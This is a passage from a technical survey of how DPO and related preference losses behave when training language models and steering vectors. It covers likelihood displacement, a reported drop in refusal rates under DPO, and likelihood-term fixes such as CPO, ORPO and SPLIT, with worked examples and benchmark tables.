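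| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

(The other spellings differ only in a capital letter or a leading space.)

The probability went to harmless variants of the chosen token when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but much of it could go to the opposite answer when their meanings were similar. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, competition between many training examples, or likelihood training before DPO. None of these can be necessary, because Razin and colleagues saw displacement with an eight-billion-parameter model and one prompt, and in models that had skipped the likelihood stage.

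A model with one activation coordinate shows how "Yes" can gain. The last layer's activation h determines each token's logit through the unembedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for every token. Here each list is a single number: 2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". A token's logit is that number times h, plus a constant. For two single tokens, as *MetaSteer* (2026) notes, the gradient of the log-probability gap with respect to h is the difference between their two lists. For "No" over "Never" it is −1 − (−2) = 1, so DPO increases h. If h increases by 1, the probabilities change as follows:

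| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| No | −1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Never | −2 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

"No" has gone from 17 to 46 times as likely as "Never", but the model now usually answers "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancelled most of their shared negative meaning and left a direction that points towards "Yes". Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but Razin and colleagues found that the difference between two tokens' lists often has a large part perpendicular to the chosen token's list. Tokens gain according to how well they line up with the difference, so an unrelated or opposite token can gain the most.

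### A score for risky pairs, and a loss of refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from a simplified model in which the unembedding matrix and the last-layer activation in every context can change freely. Let H_w be the sum of the last-layer activations over the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

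H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This score has the same form as the gradient condition, but with summed activations in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

To test the prediction, they scored every pair in UltraFeedback and selected five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a model with DPO on each group. For every model they tried, groups with higher scores had more displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in the low-scoring groups and much less likely in the high-scoring ones. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Nearly all activations point in broadly similar directions, so extra tokens in the rejected response tend to raise H_w·H_l.

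Razin and colleagues then looked at a case where displacement does harm. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. For each request they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a separate reward model picked the chosen one. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

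DPO had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar drops on new requests. The result resembles "No" over "Never", because a comparison of two refusals says little about refusing and pushes down much of what they share. (Training only on pairs without any refusal also lowered the rates.)

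Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores reversed the result, so that both models refused more often than before training. Filtering worked as long as it kept no more than about 15 per cent of the pairs. So the loss could teach refusal when the two responses in a pair differed enough, but in most pairs sampled from these models they didn't. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

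### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland looked for these other responses in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text all became less likely. At each position in the chosen response, they also recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model ranked first. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a bigger gain than plain likelihood training had given the chosen responses (−130 to −90).

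Ren and Sutherland attribute the drop in the chosen response's probability to what they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down a token reverses the likelihood gradient, so its logit falls and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.049 and 0.001, and one step of size 1 pushes down the last token. The probabilities become 0.887, 0.087, 0.026 and 0.0002. The second and third tokens lose almost half their probability to the first, even though the step targeted only the last.

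The effect is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that process images and text, with squeezing appearing when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". Ren and Sutherland also trained a model on both responses by plain likelihood before DPO, so that the rejected one would no longer be improbable, and this weakened the squeezing. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose this model's answers over those of an ordinary DPO model 69 per cent of the time, and Claude chose them 60 per cent of the time.

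Razin and colleagues accept that squeezing happens but dispute that it causes displacement. If the responses are single tokens and the activation h stays fixed, the chosen token can't become less likely, because the upward push on it offsets the squeezing. That proof doesn't cover full responses. Once the two responses diverge, the rejected tokens follow a context that the chosen response never reaches, and no upward push offsets the squeezing there. But this squeezing can affect the chosen response only through parameters shared between contexts, so the explanation again depends on the two responses' gradients. Squeezing seems to explain where the probability goes better than it explains why the chosen response loses it.

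### Harmless and harmful displacement

A fall in the chosen response's likelihood doesn't by itself mean worse output. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. If a warm reply to a lonely user becomes less likely because other warm replies have become more likely, the steering has worked. Some evidence for this kind of spillover comes from *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), where a single training step made responses with a similar meaning to the chosen one more likely too.

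Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, since DPO has improved many models there. It is riskier when few responses are acceptable. If the correct solution to a maths problem loses probability, almost all of it goes to wrong solutions. For steering, a request such as "be warmer" has many good answers, while "state the correct fact" may have only one. The log-likelihood of the chosen response doesn't show whether the lost probability went to good or bad responses, so a developer also has to read or score what the steered model writes.

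### Does it happen with steering vectors?

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring displacement with frozen weights. They trained Pythia-2.8B with QLoRA, which adds low-rank adapters to a frozen, compressed copy of the model. The chosen and rejected responses often became less likely together, both with DPO and with IPO, another margin loss. So freezing the weights doesn't prevent displacement. But adapters usually have far more trainable parameters than a steering vector, and the training pairs were general chat preferences rather than examples of one behaviour.

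We found no published measurement of the chosen response's own log-likelihood when only a single vector is trained. Kirk and colleagues shortlisted their BiPO vectors by perplexity and by the difference in log-probability between the warm and the cool reply. That difference, or margin, can be just as large when both replies have become less likely. Any claim that DPO causes displacement in steering vectors is therefore an inference from experiments that trained more parameters.

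The mathematics partly supports the inference. The gradient condition applies to any number of parameters, but having fewer parameters leaves fewer ways to separate two responses. With only one trainable parameter, each response's gradient is a single number. If the two gradients have the same sign and the rejected response's is larger in magnitude, DPO must lower the chosen response's probability.

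Razin and colleagues' formula for single tokens supports the same conclusion. Part of it comes from training the unembedding matrix, and this part can only make the chosen token more likely. Steering leaves that matrix frozen, which removes this part and leaves only the effect of moving the activation, as a steering vector does. In the one-coordinate example, increasing h by 1 is the same as adding a steering vector of 1 at the last layer.

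The argument is weaker for longer responses. In the simplified model behind CHES, the similarities between activations matter only because the two responses share a trainable unembedding matrix. Freezing that matrix removes those terms, so a high CHES score may not predict displacement when only a vector is trained. Results from training all the weights may not carry over either, because the dot product g_w·g_l sums contributions from every parameter, whereas a vector's gradient corresponds to the bias of one layer. The sum can be positive even if that layer's contribution is negative.

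Displacement is also unlikely at the start of training for the improbable concepts in AxBench. In the pair about noble houses, the casino prose has many more surprising tokens than the plain list, so g_w is probably longer than g_l. If so, the chosen response can't become less likely at first. BiPO's low scores on such concepts more likely come from a pair's weight shrinking too early, at least until the list becomes improbable enough for g_l to be longer than g_w.

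The chosen response is more likely to lose probability when the two responses in a pair are closely matched. The gradients for praise and a complaint, for example, may be similar in size and share a large component, and a longer rejected response can then make the chosen one less likely. Cao and colleagues' vectors did produce more of the intended behaviour on pairs of this kind, which rules out catastrophic displacement there but not benign displacement.

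Xu and colleagues' DPO-style vector is harder to interpret. It barely changed the model's open-ended answers, which could be due to displacement or to a weight that faded before the chosen responses had gained much. Displacement would push the chosen response's log-likelihood below its starting value during training, whereas with early fading it could rise a little and then level off.

Checking would cost almost nothing, because the trainer already computes both log-likelihoods for the loss and only has to record them separately. A developer can even test for displacement before training. At the start, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so for a small gradient step on the whole dataset, the condition applies to the average g_w and the average g_l. For a steering vector, each average is a list of a few thousand numbers. (AdamW rescales the coordinates separately, so its first step can differ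 from this prediction.)

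## Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response

If a preference loss can make the chosen response less likely, an obvious repair is to add a term that rewards the chosen response's likelihood directly. The simplest version adds λ times the plain likelihood gradient to the DPO step, so the parameters move along

(g_w − g_l) + λg_w.

In the example with g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (2, 1), this step is (λ − 1, λ). The chosen response's log-likelihood changes by 2λ − 1, the rejected one's by 3λ − 2, and the margin by 1 − λ.

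| λ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.75 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +3 | +4 | −1 |

λ must be between 0.5 and 1 for the chosen response to become more likely and the margin to grow. Below 0.5 the chosen response still becomes less likely, and above 1 the margin shrinks. Between two-thirds and 1, the rejected response also becomes more likely, but more slowly than the chosen one.

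For any pair in which DPO would lower the chosen response, the two limits are

λ > g_w·g_l / ‖g_w‖² − 1 and λ < ‖g_w − g_l‖² / (g_w·g_l − ‖g_w‖²).

The lower limit is below the upper one unless the two gradients are parallel. With a single trainable number they are always parallel, so no λ works. A steering vector has thousands of numbers, so nearly every pair has a range of λ that works, but the same λ has to work for all the pairs.

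### Likelihood next to DPO

In 2024, Pang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the likelihood term to DPO like this:

L = −log σ(βm) − (κ/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x).

Here m is DPO's margin and |y⁺| the chosen response's length in tokens. They used κ = 1 and β = 0.1. The DPO part of the gradient carries the factor βσ(−βm), so the λ of the example is

λ = κ / (|y⁺| βσ(−βm)).

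This λ isn't constant, because σ(−βm) shrinks as the margin grows. For a chosen response of 100 tokens it develops as follows:

| Margin m | σ(−βm) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 15 |

If the gradients in the example stayed fixed, the chosen response would become less likely until the margin reached about 14, then more likely. The margin would stop growing at about 22. Training would therefore begin as DPO and end close to plain likelihood training.

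Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response during training could help with the improbable responses in AxBench. The term is outside the sigmoid, so it still provides a gradient after the DPO term's gradient has become small.

Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a grade-school maths dataset, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then trained the model's own parameters and measured accuracy on new problems.

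| Training | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Likelihood on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Likelihood on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO plus likelihood | 73.1 |

After three more rounds, each with new pairs from the latest model, accuracy reached 81.6 per cent. The chosen solutions became less likely under DPO and more likely under the combined loss. Under likelihood training alone, the rejected solutions gained almost as much likelihood as the chosen ones, which resembles the (1, 1) step in the two-number example. The fourth row of the table shows that likelihood training before DPO was not a substitute for the likelihood term during DPO.

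The extra term is well suited to maths, where probability displaced from the chosen response mostly moves to wrong solutions. *AIPO* (2024) describes a DPO variant that kept improving while the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. The researchers still added a likelihood term because they thought rapid changes in a model's output distribution might be unstable.

### A derivation, and a much smaller weight

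Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive nearly the same loss from a worry about the reward model. Comparisons only cover some responses, so a reward model can fit them all and still overrate a response that nobody has judged. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the language model that does best against the least favourable reward model, among those that fit the comparisons reasonably well. Solving this problem gives

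L = −log σ(βm) − ηβ log p(y⁺ | x).

They illustrate the problem with three responses, which could be praise, a complaint and gibberish. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only comparison favours praise over the complaint. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the complaint has probability zero, however the rest is divided, so a model that writes praise half the time and gibberish the other half has the same loss as one that always writes praise. Adding the likelihood term breaks this tie because that term is lowest when praise has all the probability.

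They prove that the shortfall from a good model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the good responses. This guarantee, like DPO's, doesn't extend to a steering vector, but their remark about gradients does. For a single pair, β changes only the size of DPO's step, while the likelihood term changes its direction.

With η = 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues chose, the λ of the example is η/σ(−βm), which starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.5 only when the pair's weight, σ(−βm), has fallen to 0.01. Even so, the chosen responses' log-probabilities ended notably higher than under DPO in both of their training runs, on models of around seven billion parameters, apparently because the likelihood term's small effect doesn't fade and so accumulates over training.

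The effect on quality was modest. GPT-4 preferred the new loss to DPO in 56 per cent of comparisons for one model and 54 per cent for the other. Each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about four points, so neither lead is reliable by itself. Scores on two public chat benchmarks also rose, one of them by only 0.15 points out of 100.

### Changes inside the comparison

Two other losses alter the comparison itself. Let c be the change in the chosen response's log-likelihood relative to the reference model, and r the same change for the rejected response, so that DPO is −log σ(β(c − r)). DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen response falls below its reference level:

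L = −log σ(β[c − r − μ max(0, −c)]).

When c is positive, this is ordinary DPO. When c is negative, the bracket becomes (1 + μ)c − r, and the loss pushes the chosen response up 1 + μ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. In the two-number example, μ plays the same role as λ, and any μ above 0.5 stops the fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

The penalty also restores the pair's weight. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 20 nats and that of the rejected one by 60. Under DPO the margin is 40, so at β = 0.1 the pair's weight is 0.02. With the penalty at μ = 5, the bracket is −20 + 60 − 100 = −60, and the weight is 0.998.

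DPO-Positive guards against displacement but does nothing more for a chosen response that starts out improbable. If the casino prose about noble houses starts at a log-probability of −200, the loss keeps it from falling lower, but the model would still practically never write it.

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, weakens the push on the rejected response instead:

L = −log σ(β[c − f r]), with f between 0 and 1.

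In the example, the step is now g_w − f g_l. The chosen response changes by 2 − 3f and the margin by 2f − 1, so both grow only if f lies between one half and two-thirds. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally for a single small step. Compared with DPO, the chosen response gains an amount proportional to (1 − f)g_w·g_l, and the margin changes by an amount proportional to (1 − f)(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²). They computed g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and found that it was negative for 81.7 per cent of test pairs. For those pairs, the margin would be smaller than with DPO.

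Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1 to lose little of the margin. At f = 0.95, the chosen response in the example still falls by 0.85, compared with 1 under DPO, so the recommended setting reduces displacement in a badly entangled pair but does not reverse it. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, and in direct comparisons of answers, but they trained all the weights of models with seven and eight billion parameters.

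DPO-Shift also keeps the terms for both responses inside the sigmoid, so their gradients shrink together once a pair looks well separated. It therefore shares DPO's difficulty with very improbable responses, although a small f delays the shrinking if the separation comes from the rejected response becoming less probable.

### CPO and a test on a translation adapter

The closest early test to steering comes from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, proposed CPO, which drops the reference model and adds the likelihood term at full strength:

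L = −log σ(β log p(y⁺ | x) − β log p(y⁻ | x)) − log p(y⁺ | x).

They trained only a rank-16 LoRA adapter with 12 million parameters, about 0.1 per cent of the model's 13 billion. For each sentence they collected three translations: one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by the model itself. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated all three. The highest-rated became the chosen translation and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. The table gives averages over five languages in each direction.

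| Loss | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Plain likelihood | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO plus likelihood | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

DPO alone made the translations slightly worse, and adding the likelihood term improved all four scores. Removing the reference model as well further improved translation from English but made no real difference to translation into English. When scores on either measure differ by 1.24 points, human judges prefer the higher-scoring translations about 80 per cent of the time.

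Plain likelihood training was at a disadvantage in this comparison. The adapter had already gone through likelihood training on good human translations, and some of the new chosen translations could be the model's own output, which already has high probability under the model. A steering vector starts untrained, so it has more to gain from likelihood training. The same scoring models also picked the training pairs and graded the results. Human raters scored CPO above the starting model on 400 Chinese sentences, 5.16 to 4.86 out of 6, but they didn't compare it with the other losses.

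In CPO's formula, the size of the gradient with respect to the chosen response's log-likelihood is at most β = 0.1 from the preference term and 1 from the likelihood term, so their ratio λ is at least 10. With over nine-tenths of that gradient coming from the likelihood term, CPO should have scored much closer to plain likelihood training than it did. This may be because the code averages the likelihood term over tokens, as training software often does. For a 40-token chosen translation that starts as likely as the rejected one, λ would then start at 0.5.

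Xu, Sharaf and colleagues also replaced the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones in which words had been randomly deleted and swapped. For translation from English, this lowered the KIWI-XXL score from 85.74 to 83.13. Rejected translations were evidently more useful when they were plausible but had real flaws, much as BiPO did best on pairs of answers that the model could plausibly have written.

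### ORPO, and a case where the preference term adds nothing

ORPO, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, also needs no reference model. Let P be the typical token probability in a response, meaning the exponential of its average log-likelihood per token. ORPO compares odds, P/(1 − P), instead of probabilities:

L = −log P⁺ − λ′ log σ(log[P⁺/(1 − P⁺)] − log[P⁻/(1 − P⁻)]).

Odds rise steeply as P approaches 1, so the second term pushes harder on whichever response is already more likely. If the chosen response has an average log-probability of −2 per token and the rejected one −0.5, the values of P are 0.14 and 0.61, and the second term pushes the rejected response down 2.2 times as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. With λ′ = 0.1, however, the likelihood term makes the total push on the chosen response almost five times the push on the rejected one, so ORPO is mainly likelihood training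 with a mild correction.

Hong and colleagues, like Pang and colleagues, had seen likelihood training raise the probability of rejected responses along with that of chosen ones. The correction addresses this, but with a ratio of five to one, both probabilities would still rise in the two-number example.

Adding a likelihood term to a preference loss can make little difference. In *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on Qwen2-Audio to grade recordings of English learners. They created the preference pairs by moving grades up or down by two to four points. SimPO alone sometimes made the model ignore the instructions in the prompt, so they added the likelihood loss with a weight of 0.1.

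When the model graded sounds, words and sentences together, the combined loss and plain likelihood training gave almost the same correlations with the human grades. Both reached 0.72 for the sentence's overall grade. The largest difference was for word stress, where the correlation was 0.08 with the combined loss and 0.11 with plain likelihood.

This is what we would expect from the softmax derivative, since the chosen and rejected answers differ in only a few digits and likelihood training already lowers the probability of the wrong digits.

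### Measuring preference and utility separately

The most direct test of a likelihood term in steering is SPLIT, a loss that Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind CPO) proposed in their 2026 comparison of interventions. They first separate steering's effects on preference and utility. Preference is the model's leaning towards the wanted behaviour, and utility is its ability to write a coherent, relevant answer, whether or not the answer shows that behaviour.

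To measure both from one pair of answers, they assume that

p(y⁺ | x) = P(useful) × P(wanted) and p(y⁻ | x) = P(useful) × P(unwanted),

where P(wanted) and P(unwanted) add up to 1. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(useful), so the preference log-odds are simply log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x), the margin without a reference model. Adding the equations gives P(useful) = p(y⁺ | x) + p(y⁻ | x), and the utility log-odds are

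log[P(useful) / (1 − P(useful))].

For the restaurant reviews with log-probabilities of −40 and −43, the utility log-odds are about −39.95. If both log-probabilities fall by 100 nats, the utility log-odds fall to about −139.95, while the preference log-odds stay at 3.

Despite their name, the utility log-odds for long answers measure only how probable two particular texts are. They almost equal the log-likelihood of the likelier answer and never exceed it by more than about 0.7. A steered model that writes other, equally good reviews would therefore lose utility by this measure, so benign displacement would look like damage.

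The independence assumption is also less of an empirical claim than it sounds. Any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 can be split this way, so no measurement could contradict it. What matters is whether the resulting numbers deserve their names. The two answers about noble houses differ in more than gambling, and the formula counts the whole gap as preference. (Xu and colleagues also allow per-token averages for answers of unequal length. With averages of −0.5 for both answers, the two "probabilities" add up to 1.21, and the utility log-odds don't exist.)

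### How the two measures respond to the steering factor

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility while varying the steering factor α for vectors, LoRA adapters and direct updates to one weight matrix. The curves had similar shapes for all three methods, under both likelihood training and RePS. Preference rises roughly in a straight line for small factors, then flattens out. Utility is highest near α = 0, sometimes slightly to one side, and falls as α moves away from zero in either direction before levelling off.

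Their explanation is that a model's activations normally stay close to a limited region, and later layers can only process activations near it reliably. They describe the loss of reliability with

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−k),

where α₀ marks the most reliable point, L sets how far the factor can move before reliability drops, and k sets how steeply it drops. Preference log-odds follow (aα + b)D(α) + e, and utility log-odds follow b′D(α) + e′.

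With α₀ = 0, L = 100, k = 1, a = 1 and the other constants at zero, a factor of 2 gives a preference of 1.9, a factor of 10 gives 5, and a factor of 30 gives only 3. D falls from 0.96 to 0.5 and then 0.1. Raising the strength eventually lowers utility without increasing preference.

These curves fit the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 is a perfect fit). But D has separate constants for positive and negative factors, which gives the preference curve nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth shapes. When Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training examples and applied them to test examples, R² for preference on AxBench fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 for trained vectors and DiffMean. For the weight updates it was negative, which is worse than predicting the average everywhere. The general shape is credible, but the fit is weak evidence that activation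 regions explain it.

### SPLIT's loss, inside and outside the hinge

SPLIT rewards the likelihood of both answers and adds a hinge, a penalty that applies only while the gap between them is too small. Let g be the preference log-odds. The loss is

L = −λ₊ log p(y⁺ | x) − λ₋ log p(y⁻ | x) + ρ max(0, θ − g),

where θ is the target gap and ρ the weight of the hinge. While g is below θ, the last term equals ρθ − ρ log p(y⁺ | x) + ρ log p(y⁻ | x). Collecting the terms gives the net push on each answer:

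| Gap g | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below θ | up, with weight λ₊ + ρ | down, with weight ρ − λ₋ |
| Above θ | up, with weight λ₊ | up, with weight λ₋ |

If λ₋ is larger than ρ, the loss never pushes down the likelihood of the rejected answer, and SPLIT is likelihood training on both answers with unequal weights.

Suppose λ₊ = λ₋ = 1 and ρ = 4 in the two-number example. When the gap is below the target θ, the step is 5g_w − 3g_l. The chosen answer gains 1 and the rejected one doesn't change, so the gap grows by 1. When the gap is above θ, the step is g_w + g_l = (3, 2). The chosen answer gains 5 and the rejected one gains 8, so the gap shrinks by 3, and the hinge turns back on once the gap falls below θ. Training would hold the gap near θ while making both answers more likely. DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

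In AxBench, the rejected answer is an ordinary, helpful one, so rewarding it keeps its probability high and discourages the vector from damaging the model's general writing. The fixed weights also matter, because a loss that maximised the utility log-odds themselves would put nearly all its weight on the likelier answer of each pair. For casino prose at −200 and a plain list at −50, it would train the model to write the list.

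### SPLIT against likelihood training and RePS

Xu and colleagues trained all three losses on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows AxBench steering scores from 0 to 2 and, in brackets, scores from 0 to 4 for power-seeking in open-ended answers.

| Model and intervention | Likelihood | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, vector | 1.449 (3.30) | 1.555 (3.61) | 1.648 (3.62) |
| Gemma, LoRA | 1.519 (3.41) | 1.653 (3.44) | 1.641 (3.56) |
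| Gemma, weight update | 1.454 (3.50) | 1.636 (3.39) | 1.623 (3.59) |
| Qwen, vector | 1.580 (3.58) | 1.641 (3.63) | 1.650 (3.65) |
| Qwen, LoRA | 1.318 (3.05) | 1.401 (3.34) | 1.636 (3.59) |
| Qwen, weight update | 1.129 (3.53) | 1.416 (3.24) | 1.433 (3.66) |

SPLIT beats plain likelihood training in all six rows on both measures, by an average of 0.20 on AxBench. Its lead over RePS on AxBench averages 0.05 and comes mostly from one row, Qwen with LoRA. On Gemma, RePS is slightly ahead with LoRA and with weight updates.

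In those two rows, SPLIT still has the higher concept mark (with LoRA, 1.775 against 1.738), so its lower steering score probably comes from worse instruction following or less fluent writing. A loss designed to protect utility should have the opposite effect, but differences of 0.01 are far too small to support a conclusion.

With 80 test instructions, each AxBench score has a standard error of about 0.08, so SPLIT's lead of 0.093 over RePS for the Gemma vector could easily be chance. Its lead over likelihood training is better supported because it appears in all six rows, but the rows aren't independent tests because they share the same 80 instructions.

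SPLIT also has four numbers to tune, λ₊, λ₋, ρ and θ, that plain likelihood training doesn't have. The paper gives no values for them and mentions only "reasonable hyperparameter tuning". Xu and colleagues divided each concept's 72 examples into 64 for training and 8 for testing, and describe no separate set for tuning. If the test instructions influenced the settings, the loss with the most settings would benefit most.

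The results also don't show which part of SPLIT helps. SPLIT scored far above Xu and colleagues' DPO-style vector, but its loss differs from the DPO-style loss in several ways besides the likelihood terms, including the hinge and the lack of a reference model. A run with λ₋ = 0 would show whether the likelihood term for the rejected answer matters. Training the same vector with DPO plus a likelihood term, at several values of λ, would show whether the fix that worked for maths and translation also works for steering.

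## How steering strength and the form of the intervention change the comparison

Apart from BiPO, the losses in the AxBench comparisons usually differ by less than 0.15, and choices unrelated to the loss can move a score much further. When Bao and colleagues tuned steering vectors on Qwen2.5-32B, training with factors from 60 to 600 gave scores of about 0.41 for plain likelihood and 0.56 for the preference loss. Their final vectors, which they trained with factors from 20 to 200, scored 0.798 and 0.947. The preference loss led by about 0.15 both times, but the better range of factors was worth about 0.39 to either loss. (The first two scores come from the tuning stage, so this is a rough comparison.)

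### Why training at a factor of 1 holds a vector back

A steering vector changes the output only if the shift αv is large enough relative to the activation. In the Gemma-2 models, the shift needs a length in the tens or hundreds. At α = 1 the shift is just v, so the vector's own length has to grow from about 1 to that size during training.

AdamW moves each coordinate by at most roughly the learning rate per update. At a learning rate of 0.04, the 36 updates of likelihood training that Wu and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B can move a coordinate by about 1.4. A vector with 2,000 coordinates can reach a length of 64 at most, and less in practice because updates partly cancel. Multiplied by a factor of 10, it could shift the activations by up to 640.

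The training factor acts partly as a learning rate. AdamW rescales the gradient, so multiplying the factor by ten has almost the same effect as multiplying both the learning rate and the starting vector by ten.

Wu and colleagues draw a new factor from a list of ten values during training. This gives the vector larger effective steps and trains it to work at several strengths. They report that without sampled factors, scores varied significantly more across tuning runs, but they show this only in a plot and don't say how large the difference was.

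Scores from the original AxBench suggest how much is at stake, since its likelihood-trained vector used a fixed factor of 1:

| Loss and training factor | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, factor 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| BiPO, factor 1 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Likelihood, sampled factors | 0.663 | 0.788 |

BiPO does better than likelihood when both train at a factor of 1, but the two results come from different papers with different tuning, so they don't establish that BiPO is the better loss at that factor. They still make it hard to say how much of BiPO's deficit with steering vectors comes from the loss.

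### Learning the factor together with the vector

Bao and colleagues train α and v at the same time and use the trained factor at test time, with no search over strengths. One update changes the shift z = αv by

Δz = Δα v + α Δv + Δα Δv.

With Adam, Δα is about as large as the factor's learning rate η_α, and each coordinate of Δv is about as large as the vector's learning rate η_v. The last term is therefore about η_α η_v per coordinate. For updates to stay useful as models get wider, this product should neither vanish nor explode, so the two learning rates should scale as reciprocals. If one doubles, the other should halve.

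The starting values follow similar reasoning. In a model of width n, the vector's coordinates start at random values of size around 1/√n, and the factor starts at β√n, where β is a constant chosen by search. At n = 2,000 and β = 2, the vector is about 1 long and the factor is about 89, so the first shift is already large.

The rule specifies how learning rates should change with width, but not what they should be. The three models in the experiments, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B, differ in width by little more than a factor of two, so the rule alone would change η_α by a factor of about 1.5. Grid search chose values from 0.01 to 20. The experiments show that the search found good settings, but barely test the scaling rule.

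In most settings where the vector acts on every token, the benefit of "joint training" probably comes mainly from a well-chosen starting factor that training barely changes. For a likelihood-trained vector of this kind in Gemma-2-9B, the factor starts at about 120 and training makes 108 updates of at most about 0.1 each, so the factor can't move by more than about 10 per cent. A similar calculation gives a limit of about 20 per cent or less in five of the six settings where the vector acts on every token. A good starting factor would still be useful, because it replaces a separate search for every vector. Bao and colleagues estimate that their initial tuning takes more compute at first but saves compute overall after about 55 vectors.

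### Steering through four prompt tokens

The second change is where the vector acts. A model stores keys and values for each prompt token, which later tokens read through attention. Applying the vector to a few prompt tokens changes their stored keys and values, so it can influence the whole response without being applied to the response's own activations. Bao and colleagues call this a prompt-only vector, and their preferred version acts on the first two and last two prompt tokens.

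They compared positions on ten concepts with three random seeds, training on wanted responses only. On Qwen2.5-32B, the best results were:

| Where the vector acts | Concept mark | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt and response token | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Every prompt token | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 1.33 | 1.16 |

The researchers picked the best concept score and the best steering score separately, so the two can come from different settings. Intervening on the whole prompt puts the most of the concept into the answer but lowers the answer's overall quality. The choice of position again makes a bigger difference than the choice of loss usually does.

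### The ranking of losses with these choices held fixed

For the main test, Bao and colleagues used 500 concepts for each Gemma-2 model and 100 for Qwen. The table gives AxBench steering scores from 0 to 2.

| Strength, position and loss | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled factors, every token, likelihood | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Sampled factors, every token, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
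| *Lead of the preference loss* | *0.093* | *0.104* | *0.149* |
| Trained factor, every token, likelihood | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Trained factor, every token, one-way loss | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| *Lead of the preference loss* | *0.033* | *0.065* | *0.063* |
| Trained factor, four prompt tokens, likelihood | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Trained factor, four prompt tokens, one-way loss | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
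| *Lead of the preference loss* | *0.045* | *0.046* | *0.053* |

(The Gemma-2 scores with sampled factors are the ones Wu and colleagues reported.)

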